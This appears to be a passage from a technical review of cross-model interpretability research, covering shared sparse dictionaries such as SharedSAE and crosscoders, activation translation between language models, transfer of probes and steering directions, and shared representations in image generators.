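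A crosscoder is a joint dictionary of features for two models, which researchers first used to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a crosscoder with two encoders, which convert the models' activations for the same text into scores for every feature. The crosscoder averages each feature's two scores, keeps the largest averages, and passes them to two decoders, one for each model. If a feature's decoder vector is long for one model and close to zero for the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first model.

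In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built a joint dictionary for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images and text), and a transformer trained to classify photographs. At each training step, they randomly picked one model to encode a batch of images, and each model's decoder had to reconstruct that model's activations from the shared code. The resulting features ranged from colors and curves to animal haunches and the faces of crowds. Features that all three models used tended to be more important. DINOv2 had some features that the other two lacked.

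SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues introduced in September 2026, does this for language models. (A different method for diffusion models has the same name.) They trained it on four models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at once. Training works as follows:

1. The four models read the same text but may split it differently, for example "1989" as one fragment or as "198" and "9". The method finds the shortest stretches that end at the same place in all four and takes each model's activations x at the end of the stretch.
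2. Each model m has its own encoder, which computes p = W(x − b) + c and sets negative values to zero. The result, a, has one number for each dictionary feature.
3. Half of the time, the method divides each model's a by its length, adds up the four results, and keeps the 128 features with the largest totals. The other half, it picks one model at random and keeps that model's 128 largest values. Either way, all four models use the same 128 features but keep their own values for them.
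4. Each model's decoder reconstructs its activations from these values, giving x̂ₘ.
5. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activations from every other model's values, rescaled by the ratio of the lengths of the two models' p. This gives x̂ₘ→ₙ, the reconstruction of model n from model m.

With the relative error E(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² and N models, training minimizes

L = (1/N) Σₘ E(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + (1/(N(N − 1))) Σₘ≠ₙ E(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ) + L_aux/32

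The first sum covers the four reconstructions of a model from its own values, and the second covers the twelve from another model's. L_aux is a standard term that trains unused features to reduce the remaining error.

Dividing by length in step 3 matters because Gemma's activations are far larger than the others'. In an early test without this division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total and so largely determined the selection. The random single-model selection lets researchers later use the dictionary with only one model running.

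SharedSAE explains 80.3% of the variance on average when each model's encoder selects features on its own, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. The median correlation of a feature's activations between models is 0.785 for SharedSAE and 0.428 for the best matches between the separately trained SAEs.

### Does joint training create the agreement?

The second sum in the loss rewards features that have similar values in different models, and step 3 makes all four models use the same features. A high correlation after training might therefore show only that the training worked.

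SPARC, an earlier joint dictionary, shows how joint selection can hide disagreement. It selects features from the combined scores of all models. With joint selection, Ognev and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.937 for SPARC, higher than SharedSAE's 0.901. But that median covered only the roughly 7,600 of SPARC's 32,768 features that joint selection used. When each model's encoder selected features alone, three of the four models used between about 23,000 and 31,000 features, and SPARC's median fell to zero. The models still agreed on the core of about 7,600 features, but not on the others.

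SharedSAE's median fell only to 0.785. For an average stretch of text, the four encoders, choosing independently, agreed on 59 of 128 features, compared with about 3 by chance. Reconstructions from these 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

But selecting alone at test time doesn't undo the training, in which the encoders used shared selections and the loss pushed their values together. In an earlier, smaller experiment, the researchers removed the second sum from the loss. The median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, so this term accounts for part of the agreement but not most of it. The models still shared their selected features during training, which could have contributed to the remaining agreement.

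A somewhat better test is to freeze the dictionary and add a model that wasn't used to build it, so that only the new model's encoder and decoder can change. Ognev and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different form of attention from the original four models. With the frozen dictionary, Qwen3.5-2B reached 97% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE, and its features correlated with the original models' at 0.784. The new encoder learned from the original models' feature selections, but the original features could not change to fit the new model.

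Another check ignores the selection and compares only the decoder vectors. RSA between the models' arrangements of their features was 0.31, against zero for shuffled pairs. The agreement is real but much weaker than the activation correlations suggest. Joint training probably strengthens a correspondence that already exists, and nobody has measured how much of the 0.785 it adds. The factor of 1.8 is good evidence that a shared dictionary is more useful than matching SAEs afterward, but it doesn't measure how much the models had in common before joint training.

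Shared features agree less across models in their effects than in what activates them. For 90 shared features, the researchers wrote a description from the text that most activated the feature in each of four models, and all four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. They also increased each of 280 features in every model and listed the 30 word fragments that became most likely. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the agreement, because equivalent words in different languages don't count as overlap. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen.

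Steering produced a similar split. Strongly increasing the rock-layer feature made all four models write about geology. Increasing a feature that detects the names of months did not make any of them write about months, at any strength, even though the feature responds to the same thing in all four.

### Features found in only one model

Features found in only one of two models may matter more for safety than shared ones, because they could point to behavior that nobody thought to test for. Crosscoders tend to miss these features because training favors features that reduce the reconstruction error for both models over those that reduce it for only one.

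Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary into three parts: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. If F holds the feature activations and D the decoder vectors, the loss is

L = ‖X_A − F_(A and shared) D_A‖² + ‖X_B − F_(B and shared) D_B‖² + αL_aux

A feature reserved for model A never contributes to the reconstruction of model B, so training does not push it to become shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this version found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did. It also generally raised more false alarms, which the researchers consider acceptable in a safety audit.

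They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, reserving 5% of the features for single models. One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Steering it changed how much the model censored its answers on topics that are sensitive in China. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Increasing it made the model assert American superiority, but decreasing it had no interpretable effect. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, and found that GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. A standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature.

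Training fills the reserved parts of the dictionary even if neither model has exclusive features, so a feature's presence there is not evidence that it is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity separately. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to carry a feature's direction to the other model, and had another language model judge whether steering had similar effects in both. Features from the reserved parts failed to carry over more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. A failure could also come from an inaccurate map, but the steering results make the political and copyright features fairly convincing.

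Ognev and colleagues found that features that appear exclusive to one model are often shared. In a sample of 20,000 stretches of text, 1,397 features in SharedSAE seemed to belong to one model, but only 305 of them still did in a sample of 100,000. They also examined 66 features with little or no measurable correlation between models. When they ignored the selection step and checked the encoders' raw responses, 41 turned out to be shared. 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of these responded only in Gemma.

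Language models may have more features of their own than that figure suggests. The four models in SharedSAE had not gone through the later training that gives chatbots their policies on politics or copyright. SharedSAE's loss also discourages features that only one model can use, so the dictionary may omit them, and they would then be part of the variance it fails to explain.

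## Translating activations and reusing tools between models

SharedSAE gives several models the same features by training one dictionary on all of them. More often, researchers already have a probe or dictionary for one model and want to use it on another. They can translate the second model's activations by fitting a map that turns them into the activations the first model would have for the same input.

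There are three ways to test a translation. The easiest is retrieval, which checks whether a translated vector is closer to the correct target than to the vectors of, say, a thousand other texts. A harder test is whether a tool made for the receiving model works on the translated vector. The hardest is to insert the vector into the receiving model and run the remaining layers.

Good retrieval doesn't guarantee success on the other two. Suppose the correct vector is 10 units away from its nearest rival. A translation that misses by 4 units still finds the right match, but the error could lie along the direction a probe reads.

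### Stitching and relative representations

Model stitching is the hardest test of whether two networks share representations. It feeds one network's translated activations into the later layers of the other. *Back into Plato's Cave* traces stitching to a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that the early layers of image networks are more interchangeable than the later ones.

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of language models from the same family. They fitted one map up from the smaller model to the larger (T↑) and one back down (T↓). Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. If a and b are the two models' activations for the same word fragment, training minimizes

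mse(T↑(a), b) + mse(T↓(b), a) + mse(T↓(T↑(a)), a) + mse(T↑(T↓(b)), b)

where mse is the mean squared error. The first two terms make each translation accurate, and the last two make a round trip end where it started. The maps never train on the models' predictions, so the stitched models' prediction error is a fair test. Lower numbers are better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Starts in smaller, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in smaller |
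|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models. That is fair for GPT-2, where the stitched model that starts with the small model's layers and ends with the large model's is about as good as GPT-2 small. But none of the six stitched models performs better than the smaller model of its pair. The stitched Gemma has an error of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model, so it typically gives the correct next fragment about 40% of the probability that the 9B model does. The maps carry over much, but not all, of the information the later layers use.

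Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, make models comparable without fitting a map between them. Researchers choose a set of anchor inputs and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. With a clock, a dog and a tree as anchors, a photograph of a wristwatch might become the list (0.8, 0.1, 0.2). Rotating a model's space leaves these similarities unchanged, so two models with the same geometry produce the same list. A classifier trained on one model's lists therefore works on the other's. Each anchor can also be a pair, such as a photograph and its caption, which lets researchers compare a vision model with a language model. The method works less well the more the two geometries differ, whereas a fitted map can correct for stretching.

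### Translation without matched examples

Both methods require running some of the same inputs through both models. If two models have the same geometry, the shapes of their two clouds of points should be enough to match them without shared inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings. These are single vectors that search engines and similar systems use to represent a whole text.

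Each model has an input adapter A and an output adapter B, and a network T in the middle serves both models. A vector x from model 1 becomes B₂(T(A₁(x))) in the space of model 2. Training uses one set of vectors from each model, computed from different texts, and combines four goals:

- A separate network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
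- So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
- The inner product of any two vectors should be the same before and after translation.

The first goal alone allows wrong matches. If texts about clocks and texts about dogs form clusters of the same shape, a map that swaps them still produces a realistic set of vectors. The last goal rules out most such swaps, because clocks and dogs lie at different distances from everything else. In a test on one pair of models, removing either this goal or the round trip between models cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

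Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short texts, then looked for the right match among 8,192 new texts. Between models with different base networks, the translated vector was closest to the correct target 82 to 100% of the time. Between models with the same base network, the figure was at least 99%, but it was that high even without translation, so these pairs are a weak test of the method.

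Translation succeeded less often on unfamiliar material. Between models with different base networks, the success rate was 53 to 100% on 800 tweets but only 1 to 60% on 8,192 medical records. Translation into the space of CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, found 0 to 35% of the matches. Training was also unreliable between unrelated models, with only 3 of 15 runs reaching 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones. The main results come from the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead.

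The translated vectors also work with existing tools. Jha and colleagues took the embeddings of 50 company emails, translated them, and applied an existing method for reconstructing text from embeddings. They used a language model to grade the reconstructions, and for some pairs of models, up to 80% were graded as revealing information about the original email. Someone who steals a database of embeddings could therefore learn about the underlying documents without knowing which model produced the embeddings.

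This is strong evidence that text embedding models share a geometry. But these models all learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, and Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and the same kind of data. Their results also don't cover the intermediate layers that interpretability researchers usually study.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder case of matching images with text. They averaged a vision model's vectors over all the photographs in a class, such as "cat", and a language model's vectors over several phrases for that class. They then hid which image class belonged to which text class, and searched for the assignment π that makes the two tables of distances most alike:

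minimize over π: Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

Here Xᵢⱼ is the distance between image classes i and j, and Y holds the distances between text classes. If cats are closer to dogs than to airplanes in both models, that helps identify all three. But if every other class were as far from cats as from dogs, no method could use distances alone to tell cats and dogs apart.

Ten classes allow about 3.6 million assignments, few enough to check them all. Most pairs of models beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance. With DINOv2 as the vision model, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs reached 80% with one language model and 100% with another. Three faster methods found nearly optimal assignments but averaged only 19 to 38% accuracy on the problem that an exact search solved perfectly.

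For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues picked sets of classes on which the two models already agreed well. Many sets of fewer than 40 classes gave accurate matches, but picking these sets requires knowing the correct pairs in advance, so the result does not show that a typical set would work. The search also becomes impractical for much larger sets, because its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes.

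In a more realistic test, the researchers used no labels. They automatically sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters and matched the clusters with class names. The best pair of models classified 51% of the photographs correctly, and the worst 27%. *Back into Plato's Cave* objects that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic collections of images and text. The results do fit the finding that vision and language models agree far more about class averages than about individual photographs.

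### Moving dictionaries, probes and steering directions

Researchers who can run both models on the same text don't need blind methods. Chen and colleagues used their fitted maps to move interpretability tools between models of different sizes. To apply a small model's SAE to a large model, they translate the large model's activations down into the small model's space, run the SAE, and translate the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant, these steps combine into a single new SAE. Its encoder matrix is WP↓ and its decoder matrix is P↑D, where W and D are the original encoder and decoder matrices and P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the downward and upward maps.

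The new SAE works poorly without further training. The share of variance it fails to explain rises from 17% to 52% for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. One reason is that it can only read and write as many dimensions as the small model has, so it misses part of the larger model's space.

The translated SAE is a good starting point for training, however. For the larger Pythia model, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch. Fitting the maps took about 1% as much computation as a full SAE training run. But the saving assumes the small model's SAE already exists. Training that SAE from scratch takes about two thirds as much computation as training the larger one, so training it just for this purpose would use more computation than it saves.

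To find out which features carry over, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's next-fragment predictions before and after translation, and correlated the two estimates. To separate structural features from semantic ones, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." A feature for the last comma in a list fires on both sentences, while a feature for food fires on only the first.

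In GPT-2, structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific meanings, which would leave some features without a counterpart in the other model. The division into structural and semantic features is rough, because it depends on how well the rewritten text preserves structure.

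Some features also kept their function after translation. Two features in GPT-2 small have large activations but mostly act along directions that barely affect which text fragment the model favors, a pattern associated with controlling confidence. Both kept these properties in GPT-2 medium. Another feature turns off an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. In GPT-2 medium it still turned off a head, but it also turned one on, which nobody has explained.

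On average across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on all of Pythia 70M's activations was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia 160M as one trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse on programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

Steering directions gave more uneven results. Chen and colleagues computed a direction for each of 20 European languages from the difference between its average activations and those for English. They used each direction to try to make Gemma answer 163 English prompts in that language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for six of the 20.

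| Language | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B | 2B model, own direction | 2B model, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Directions from the 2B model worked more than half the time in the 9B model for six widely spoken languages, and at most 4% of the time for twelve others. Languages that are more common in web text transferred better, perhaps because the maps were trained on such text. The average over languages hides this split. It is also raised by cases like French, where the larger model's own direction hardly worked and the translated one worked far better.

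Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the special markers in chat prompts cause this, because the markers never occur in the web text used to fit the maps. The gap matters for safety-related directions, such as those that affect refusals, since researchers want them to work on conversations unlike ordinary web pages.

Chen and colleagues note that others have explored linear maps for safety applications, including Oozeer and colleagues in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). *PRISM* (2026) applies the idea to language models that call external tools. It reduces the activations of a smaller and a larger model from the same family to their main directions of variation, then fits a linear map between them using only harmless inputs. This avoids the need to collect harmful examples,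 but the map must then work on kinds of input it was not fitted on.

### One shared space for many models

The number of maps needed to translate directly between every pair of models grows quickly as models are added. Ten models need 90 maps to cover every direction, but only 20 if each model has one map to a shared space and one back. Saha and colleagues built a shared space by rotating each model's activations to fit the average of all the models, recomputing the average, and repeating until it stopped changing. Among 5,000 new images, an image's vector from one vision model was closest to the same image's vector from another 64 to 87% of the time.

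Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, designed the Universal Activation Bus, a shared space for reusing interpretability tools. They built it from four source models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) and later added OLMo 2, which has 7 billion. They took activations from the middle layer, at points in a text where all the source models end a word fragment.

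Each model m has a fixed normalization N, which puts its activations on a common scale and removes correlations between dimensions. It also has two linear adapters, A into the shared space and B out of it. Two small nonlinear networks, Φ and Ψ, serve all models:

- Into the shared space: z = Φ(Aₘ Nₘ(h))
- Out to model n: h′ = Nₙ⁻¹(Bₙ Ψ(z))

The shared space has 3,072 dimensions. Training minimizes

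L = L_self + L_cross + 0.1 · L_match

L_self is the error in reconstructing a model's activations after mapping them into the shared space and back. L_cross is the error in predicting another model's activations for the same text from those activations, through the shared space. L_match is a contrastive loss whose positive pairs are two models' vectors for the same text.

To add a model, Kim and colleagues train only the new model's two adapters and freeze everything else. The loss combines the new model's reconstruction error with the squared distance between its shared vector and the average of the four source models' shared vectors. Training requires no labels, and existing tools stay the same because the shared space does not change. With 10,000 positions of text, OLMo's vectors matched the correct text out of 3,600 in 99.6% of cases, and ten times as much text brought almost no improvement.

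Kim and colleagues then trained probes for nine properties, including toxicity, sentiment and whether a request is harmful, on shared vectors from the four source models. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.966 on the source models and, without retraining, 0.959 on OLMo. Probes trained separately on each source model averaged 0.963.

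Some of the tasks are too easy, which makes these averages look more impressive than they are. The positive examples for toxicity are online comments and the negative ones are news articles, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the type of text. Scores were lower on some tasks whose positive and negative examples came from the same dataset. On OLMo, the emotion probe scored 0.863 and the bias probe 0.853, though the bias probe had scored at least 0.956 on every source model.

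An SAE trained on the shared vectors also worked on OLMo. For the same text, OLMo shared about 24 of its 32 active features with each source model, as many as two source models shared with each other. But replacing OLMo's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised OLMo's prediction error by 0.40, compared with 0.13 for an SAE trained on OLMo alone.

The most demanding tool was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The existing one works only on Qwen2.5 7B, so the researchers connected that model to the shared space and translated the other models' activations into Qwen2.5's. They then used a classifier trained to identify the nine properties from descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations. It was right 95% of the time on those descriptions, 88 to 94% on descriptions of activations translated from the source models, and 85% on those from OLMo.

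Almost all of OLMo's shortfall came from sentiment, which the classifier recognized in only 6% of cases. The shared probe detected sentiment from OLMo very well, with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information had reached the shared space. It must have been lost in the translation into Qwen2.5 or in the description. Other tools may therefore fail on translated activations even when a probe succeeds on them.

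### Compatible and incompatible models

The name "universal" is too broad, because Kim and colleagues screened the models first. They fitted linear maps between Llama 3.2 and nine candidate models, and kept those whose map gave the right match among 4,096 texts more than half the time. Four candidates scored 98.6% or more, while the other five, versions of Phi, Gemma, Mistral, Yi and Apertus, scored 4.7% or less. The split was the same with Qwen3 as the reference.

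Counting Llama, five of the ten model families are compatible. Kim and colleagues also attached ten more models of up to 14.8 billion parameters, all with near-perfect retrieval. These came from the four source families or close relatives, so they show that the method works across model sizes but don't show that it works on new families.

The screening is open and easy to repeat, so someone with a new model can find out in advance whether it qualifies. But the probe results describe models chosen because a linear map already worked on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a probe would transfer to a model picked at random.

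A failed screen may not mean that a model has different features, either. Ognev and colleagues included a Gemma 3 model in SharedSAE alongside Llama 3.2 and found many shared features, though that model was smaller than the Gemma 3 that failed here. The results for Apertus also look odd, because the map from Llama to Apertus explained 30% of the variance, not much less than the 34.5% for OLMo, while the map in the other direction did far worse than always guessing the average. A well-fitted map between two models with nothing in common would do about as well as guessing the average, so the cause is more likely a problem with the fit, perhaps a few extreme activations. Nobody has explained why the candidates split so sharply.

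### Can the receiving model use a translated state?

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found that translated activations can closely match the receiving model's own and still be useless to it. They fitted a linear map from Pythia 160M's activations to Pythia 410M's. Once scaled to the same length, the translated activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. They gave both models 396 questions that require combining several facts, and inserted the smaller model's translated activations into the larger model about two thirds of the way through its layers.

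| What the larger model received at that layer | Answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small amount of the translated ones | 9.3% |
| A partial blend of the two | 4.9% |
| Translated activations only, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0% |

The difference between 8.8% and 9.3% is within the margin of error. Full replacement left the model almost unable to answer, and activations from the right question worked barely better than those from a wrong one. Inserting the model's own activations by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the damage.

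The lack of improvement is weak evidence. The larger model already had the full question, and the smaller model's notes probably added little, since they didn't help when passed on as ordinary text either. The damage from replacement is more informative, but a model that answers fewer than one question in ten correctly is easily disrupted. Chen and colleagues' stitched Pythia models, which were smaller still, could still predict text, though noticeably less well. Damage of that size might ruin answers that depend on several steps.

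Kim and colleagues got a better result on an easier test, in which they replaced one model's middle-layer activations with activations translated from another model, but only at the last position in the text. The receiving model predicted the same next token as it normally would 72 to 88% of the time, whereas two separate models agreed with each other 59 to 67% of the time. Prediction error rose by at most 0.07 for the four source models and by 0.27 to 0.38 for OLMo. Setting the same activations to zero raised it by more than 4, so the translated activations supplied something the later layers use.

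The receiving model still had its own activations for every earlier position, and its later layers could draw on them. When Qwen was given Llama's translated activations and a question about which AI model it was, it answered Qwen. The test shows that a model can use one translated state within its own context, but not that it can take over another model's computation.

Zhang and Xin recommend training a map to improve the receiving model's performance instead of to match activations closely. This would probably make the translations more usable, but they would be weaker evidence that the models are similar, because a map trained for performance can make two networks work together even when their internals differ.

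## What image generators share with other networks

The tools that researchers have moved between language models work on the activations of one chosen layer. In a diffusion image generator, a layer's activations also depend on the denoising step, so researchers have to account for the step as well as the layer.

The layers also do different jobs. Many generators use a U-Net. Its first blocks (groups of layers) reduce the picture to a coarse grid, its later blocks enlarge it again, and shortcuts between them carry fine detail across. Others are diffusion transformers, which divide the picture into patches as DINOv2 does. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a survey by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers find useful information in different layers, steps and attention heads, and extract it differently for each task.

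If researchers record four blocks at each of a generator's 50 steps, they get 200 representations of a station clock. They get 400 if they also record the runs without the prompt, since many text-to-image generators run both with and without the prompt at every step to strengthen its effect. A similarity score for a generator is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the step, block and prompt they used.

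### Matched units in GANs and recognition networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, avoid this problem because they turn a random vector into a picture in a single pass. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared three GANs with five recognition networks. One of the five had learned from category labels, one from captions, and three from images alone. The matching worked as follows:

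1. A GAN generated 1,600 pictures, which the researchers gave to a recognition network.
2. Each unit in either network produces a map of where in the picture it is active. The researchers resized the maps and correlated every GAN unit with every unit of the recognition network, over all pictures and positions.
3. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches.
4. They then kept the GAN units that had a partner in all the recognition networks, and grouped units that responded to the same thing.

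About 50 shared concepts typically remained. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish, a person's head and hand, contours, shading and skin tone. Labels can't explain these matches, since most of the recognition networks were trained without them. But 50 is few for networks with thousands of units, and correlation can mislead. One matched pair of units seemed to detect dogs' tongues, yet both also fired where the tongue would normally be when the dog's mouth hid it.

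The researchers also used the matches to edit pictures. Changing the GAN's units directly left visible flaws, so they changed the activation maps they wanted and searched for a random vector z that would produce them:

minimize over z: −(average correlation between the GAN's maps and the wanted maps) + a penalty on the size of z

When the target activation maps came from a photograph of a dog, a GAN trained on cats produced a cat in the same pose. Lowering the activations of one or two units emptied a beer glass or removed the food from a plate. These edits show that the matched units carry usable information about the same parts of a picture. They don't show that the units themselves produce those parts, because changing the GAN's input vector, z, also changes many other units.

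The method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suspected that the noisy input image determines each step's result more than any single unit does, and that units therefore mostly enhance what is already in the image.

### The same noise gives similar pictures

Different diffusion models can produce similar pictures. If a generator adds no further noise while making a picture, the starting noise determines the result. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) gave the same starting noise to models trained on CIFAR-10 with different architectures and training procedures, and got nearly identical pictures. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found a looser resemblance between versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator.

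Diffusion models can generate similar images even when they are trained on different pictures. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) trained models on two sets of 30,000 faces with no face in common. A U-Net, a diffusion transformer and a linear denoiser all produced visually similar faces from the same noise.

The linear denoiser is the most informative of these because it can use only the average training picture and how pixels vary together, so it has no separate feature for eyes or smiles. If it produces roughly the same face as a U-Net, the resemblance isn't good evidence that the two have the same features. In theory, the training data and the noise schedule determine what a perfect denoiser does, so any two perfect denoisers would turn the same noise into the same picture. As with Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks, equal outputs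 don't show that two networks compute them the same way.

The agreement has limits. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces gave similar results when they started from heavy noise but different ones when they cleaned up lightly noised pictures. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that with only 1,000 training faces, even slight changes to the U-Net led to different pictures from the same noise.

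Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and that noise then affects the output more than the starting noise does. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) trained two models on 500 images each. The models produced similar pictures when they received the same sequence of added noise, even from different starting noise, but not when the added noise differed. A comparison of two generators' outputs therefore has to control for the sampler as well as the seed.

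### Does the noise share a space with vision encoders?

If noise determines the picture, it must in some sense encode it. Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *The Universal Normal Embedding*, propose that generators' noise and encoders' activations are two views of one hidden space. In their hypothesis, every image corresponds to a point Z in a space where the points follow a standard normal distribution, and model i represents the image as

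Zᵢ = CᵢZ + εᵢ

where Cᵢ is a matrix specific to the model and εᵢ is noise. If this is right, a linear map should take one model's representation to another's, apart from what either matrix discards.

Researchers ran the denoising process backward (DDIM inversion) to recover the noise from which a generator would produce a given photograph. They did this for about 19,000 celebrity faces with three generators from the Stable Diffusion family, and recorded the activations of five vision encoders on the same faces. Probes on the noise predicted 40 attributes, such as smiling, only slightly less accurately than probes on the encoders. The researchers then fitted linear maps from noise to encoder activations and applied the encoders' probes to the mapped vectors, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80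 with CLIP's vectors but only 0.55 with DINOv3's.

Adding a probe's direction to the noise also changed the generated face, for example by making it smile or look older. A goatee direction changed the shape of the face as well, until the researchers removed the goatee direction's overlap with the direction for that change.

This is decent evidence that one can read and edit facial attributes linearly in the inverted noise, but weaker evidence for a single hidden space. *There and Back Again* (2024) shows that neighboring pixels in DDIM-inverted noise are more correlated than in true random noise, so traces of the photograph may survive the inversion, and a probe could read them. Reading attributes from something close to the photograph is also easier than it sounds. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes fitted to pictures of simple 3D shapes did as well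 on untrained versions of DINOv3 and CLIP as on the trained ones.

A normal distribution in both kinds of model also does not imply a common source. Generators start from normally distributed noise by design. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) derives the same tendency in encoders from the goal of keeping only information useful for prediction, without assuming that the encoder shares a space with a generator. The tests also covered only faces, which vary much less than photographs in general.

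### Training a generator to resemble an encoder

The activations inside a diffusion transformer allow a more direct comparison. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) found that these activations weakly resemble DINOv2's even though the generator isn't trained to match them, and that the resemblance grows with larger generators and longer training. Probes for image categories worked best at layer 20 and less well after it, probably because the last layers have to produce pixel detail.

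They then imposed the resemblance, a method called REPA. The generator receives a noisy picture, while DINOv2 receives the clean one. Let h be the generator's activations for one patch at a chosen layer, y DINOv2's vector for the same patch, and P a small network that converts one into the other. Training minimizes

L = L_denoise − λ · (average over patches of cos(P(h), y))

where λ sets how much the resemblance counts. This made training about 17.5 times faster. Later variants extended REPA to U-Nets and to the separate network that compresses pictures before denoising.

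Yu and colleagues thought that encoders with better recognition made better teachers. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this with 27 encoders. They measured the quality of the generated pictures by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as an image classifier represents them. Lower is better. Recognition accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 with FID, ignoring the sign. Four measures of spatial structure reached about 0.85 to 0.89. The simplest of these is

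(average similarity of nearby patches) − (average similarity of distant patches)

Three of the encoders illustrate the difference.

| Encoder used as teacher | Recognition accuracy | FID of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | 21.0 |

In a more controlled test, Singh and colleagues mixed DINOv2's summary of the whole picture into each of its patch vectors. Recognition accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local edges that predate modern vision networks, helped somewhat as teachers.

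An image generator apparently benefits much more from information about which parts of a picture belong together than from a better ability to name what is in it. Outlines and object parts are therefore more promising candidates for shared features than fine categories such as dog breeds. That information is about relations between patches within one picture, whereas most scores that compare language and vision models measure relations between pictures.

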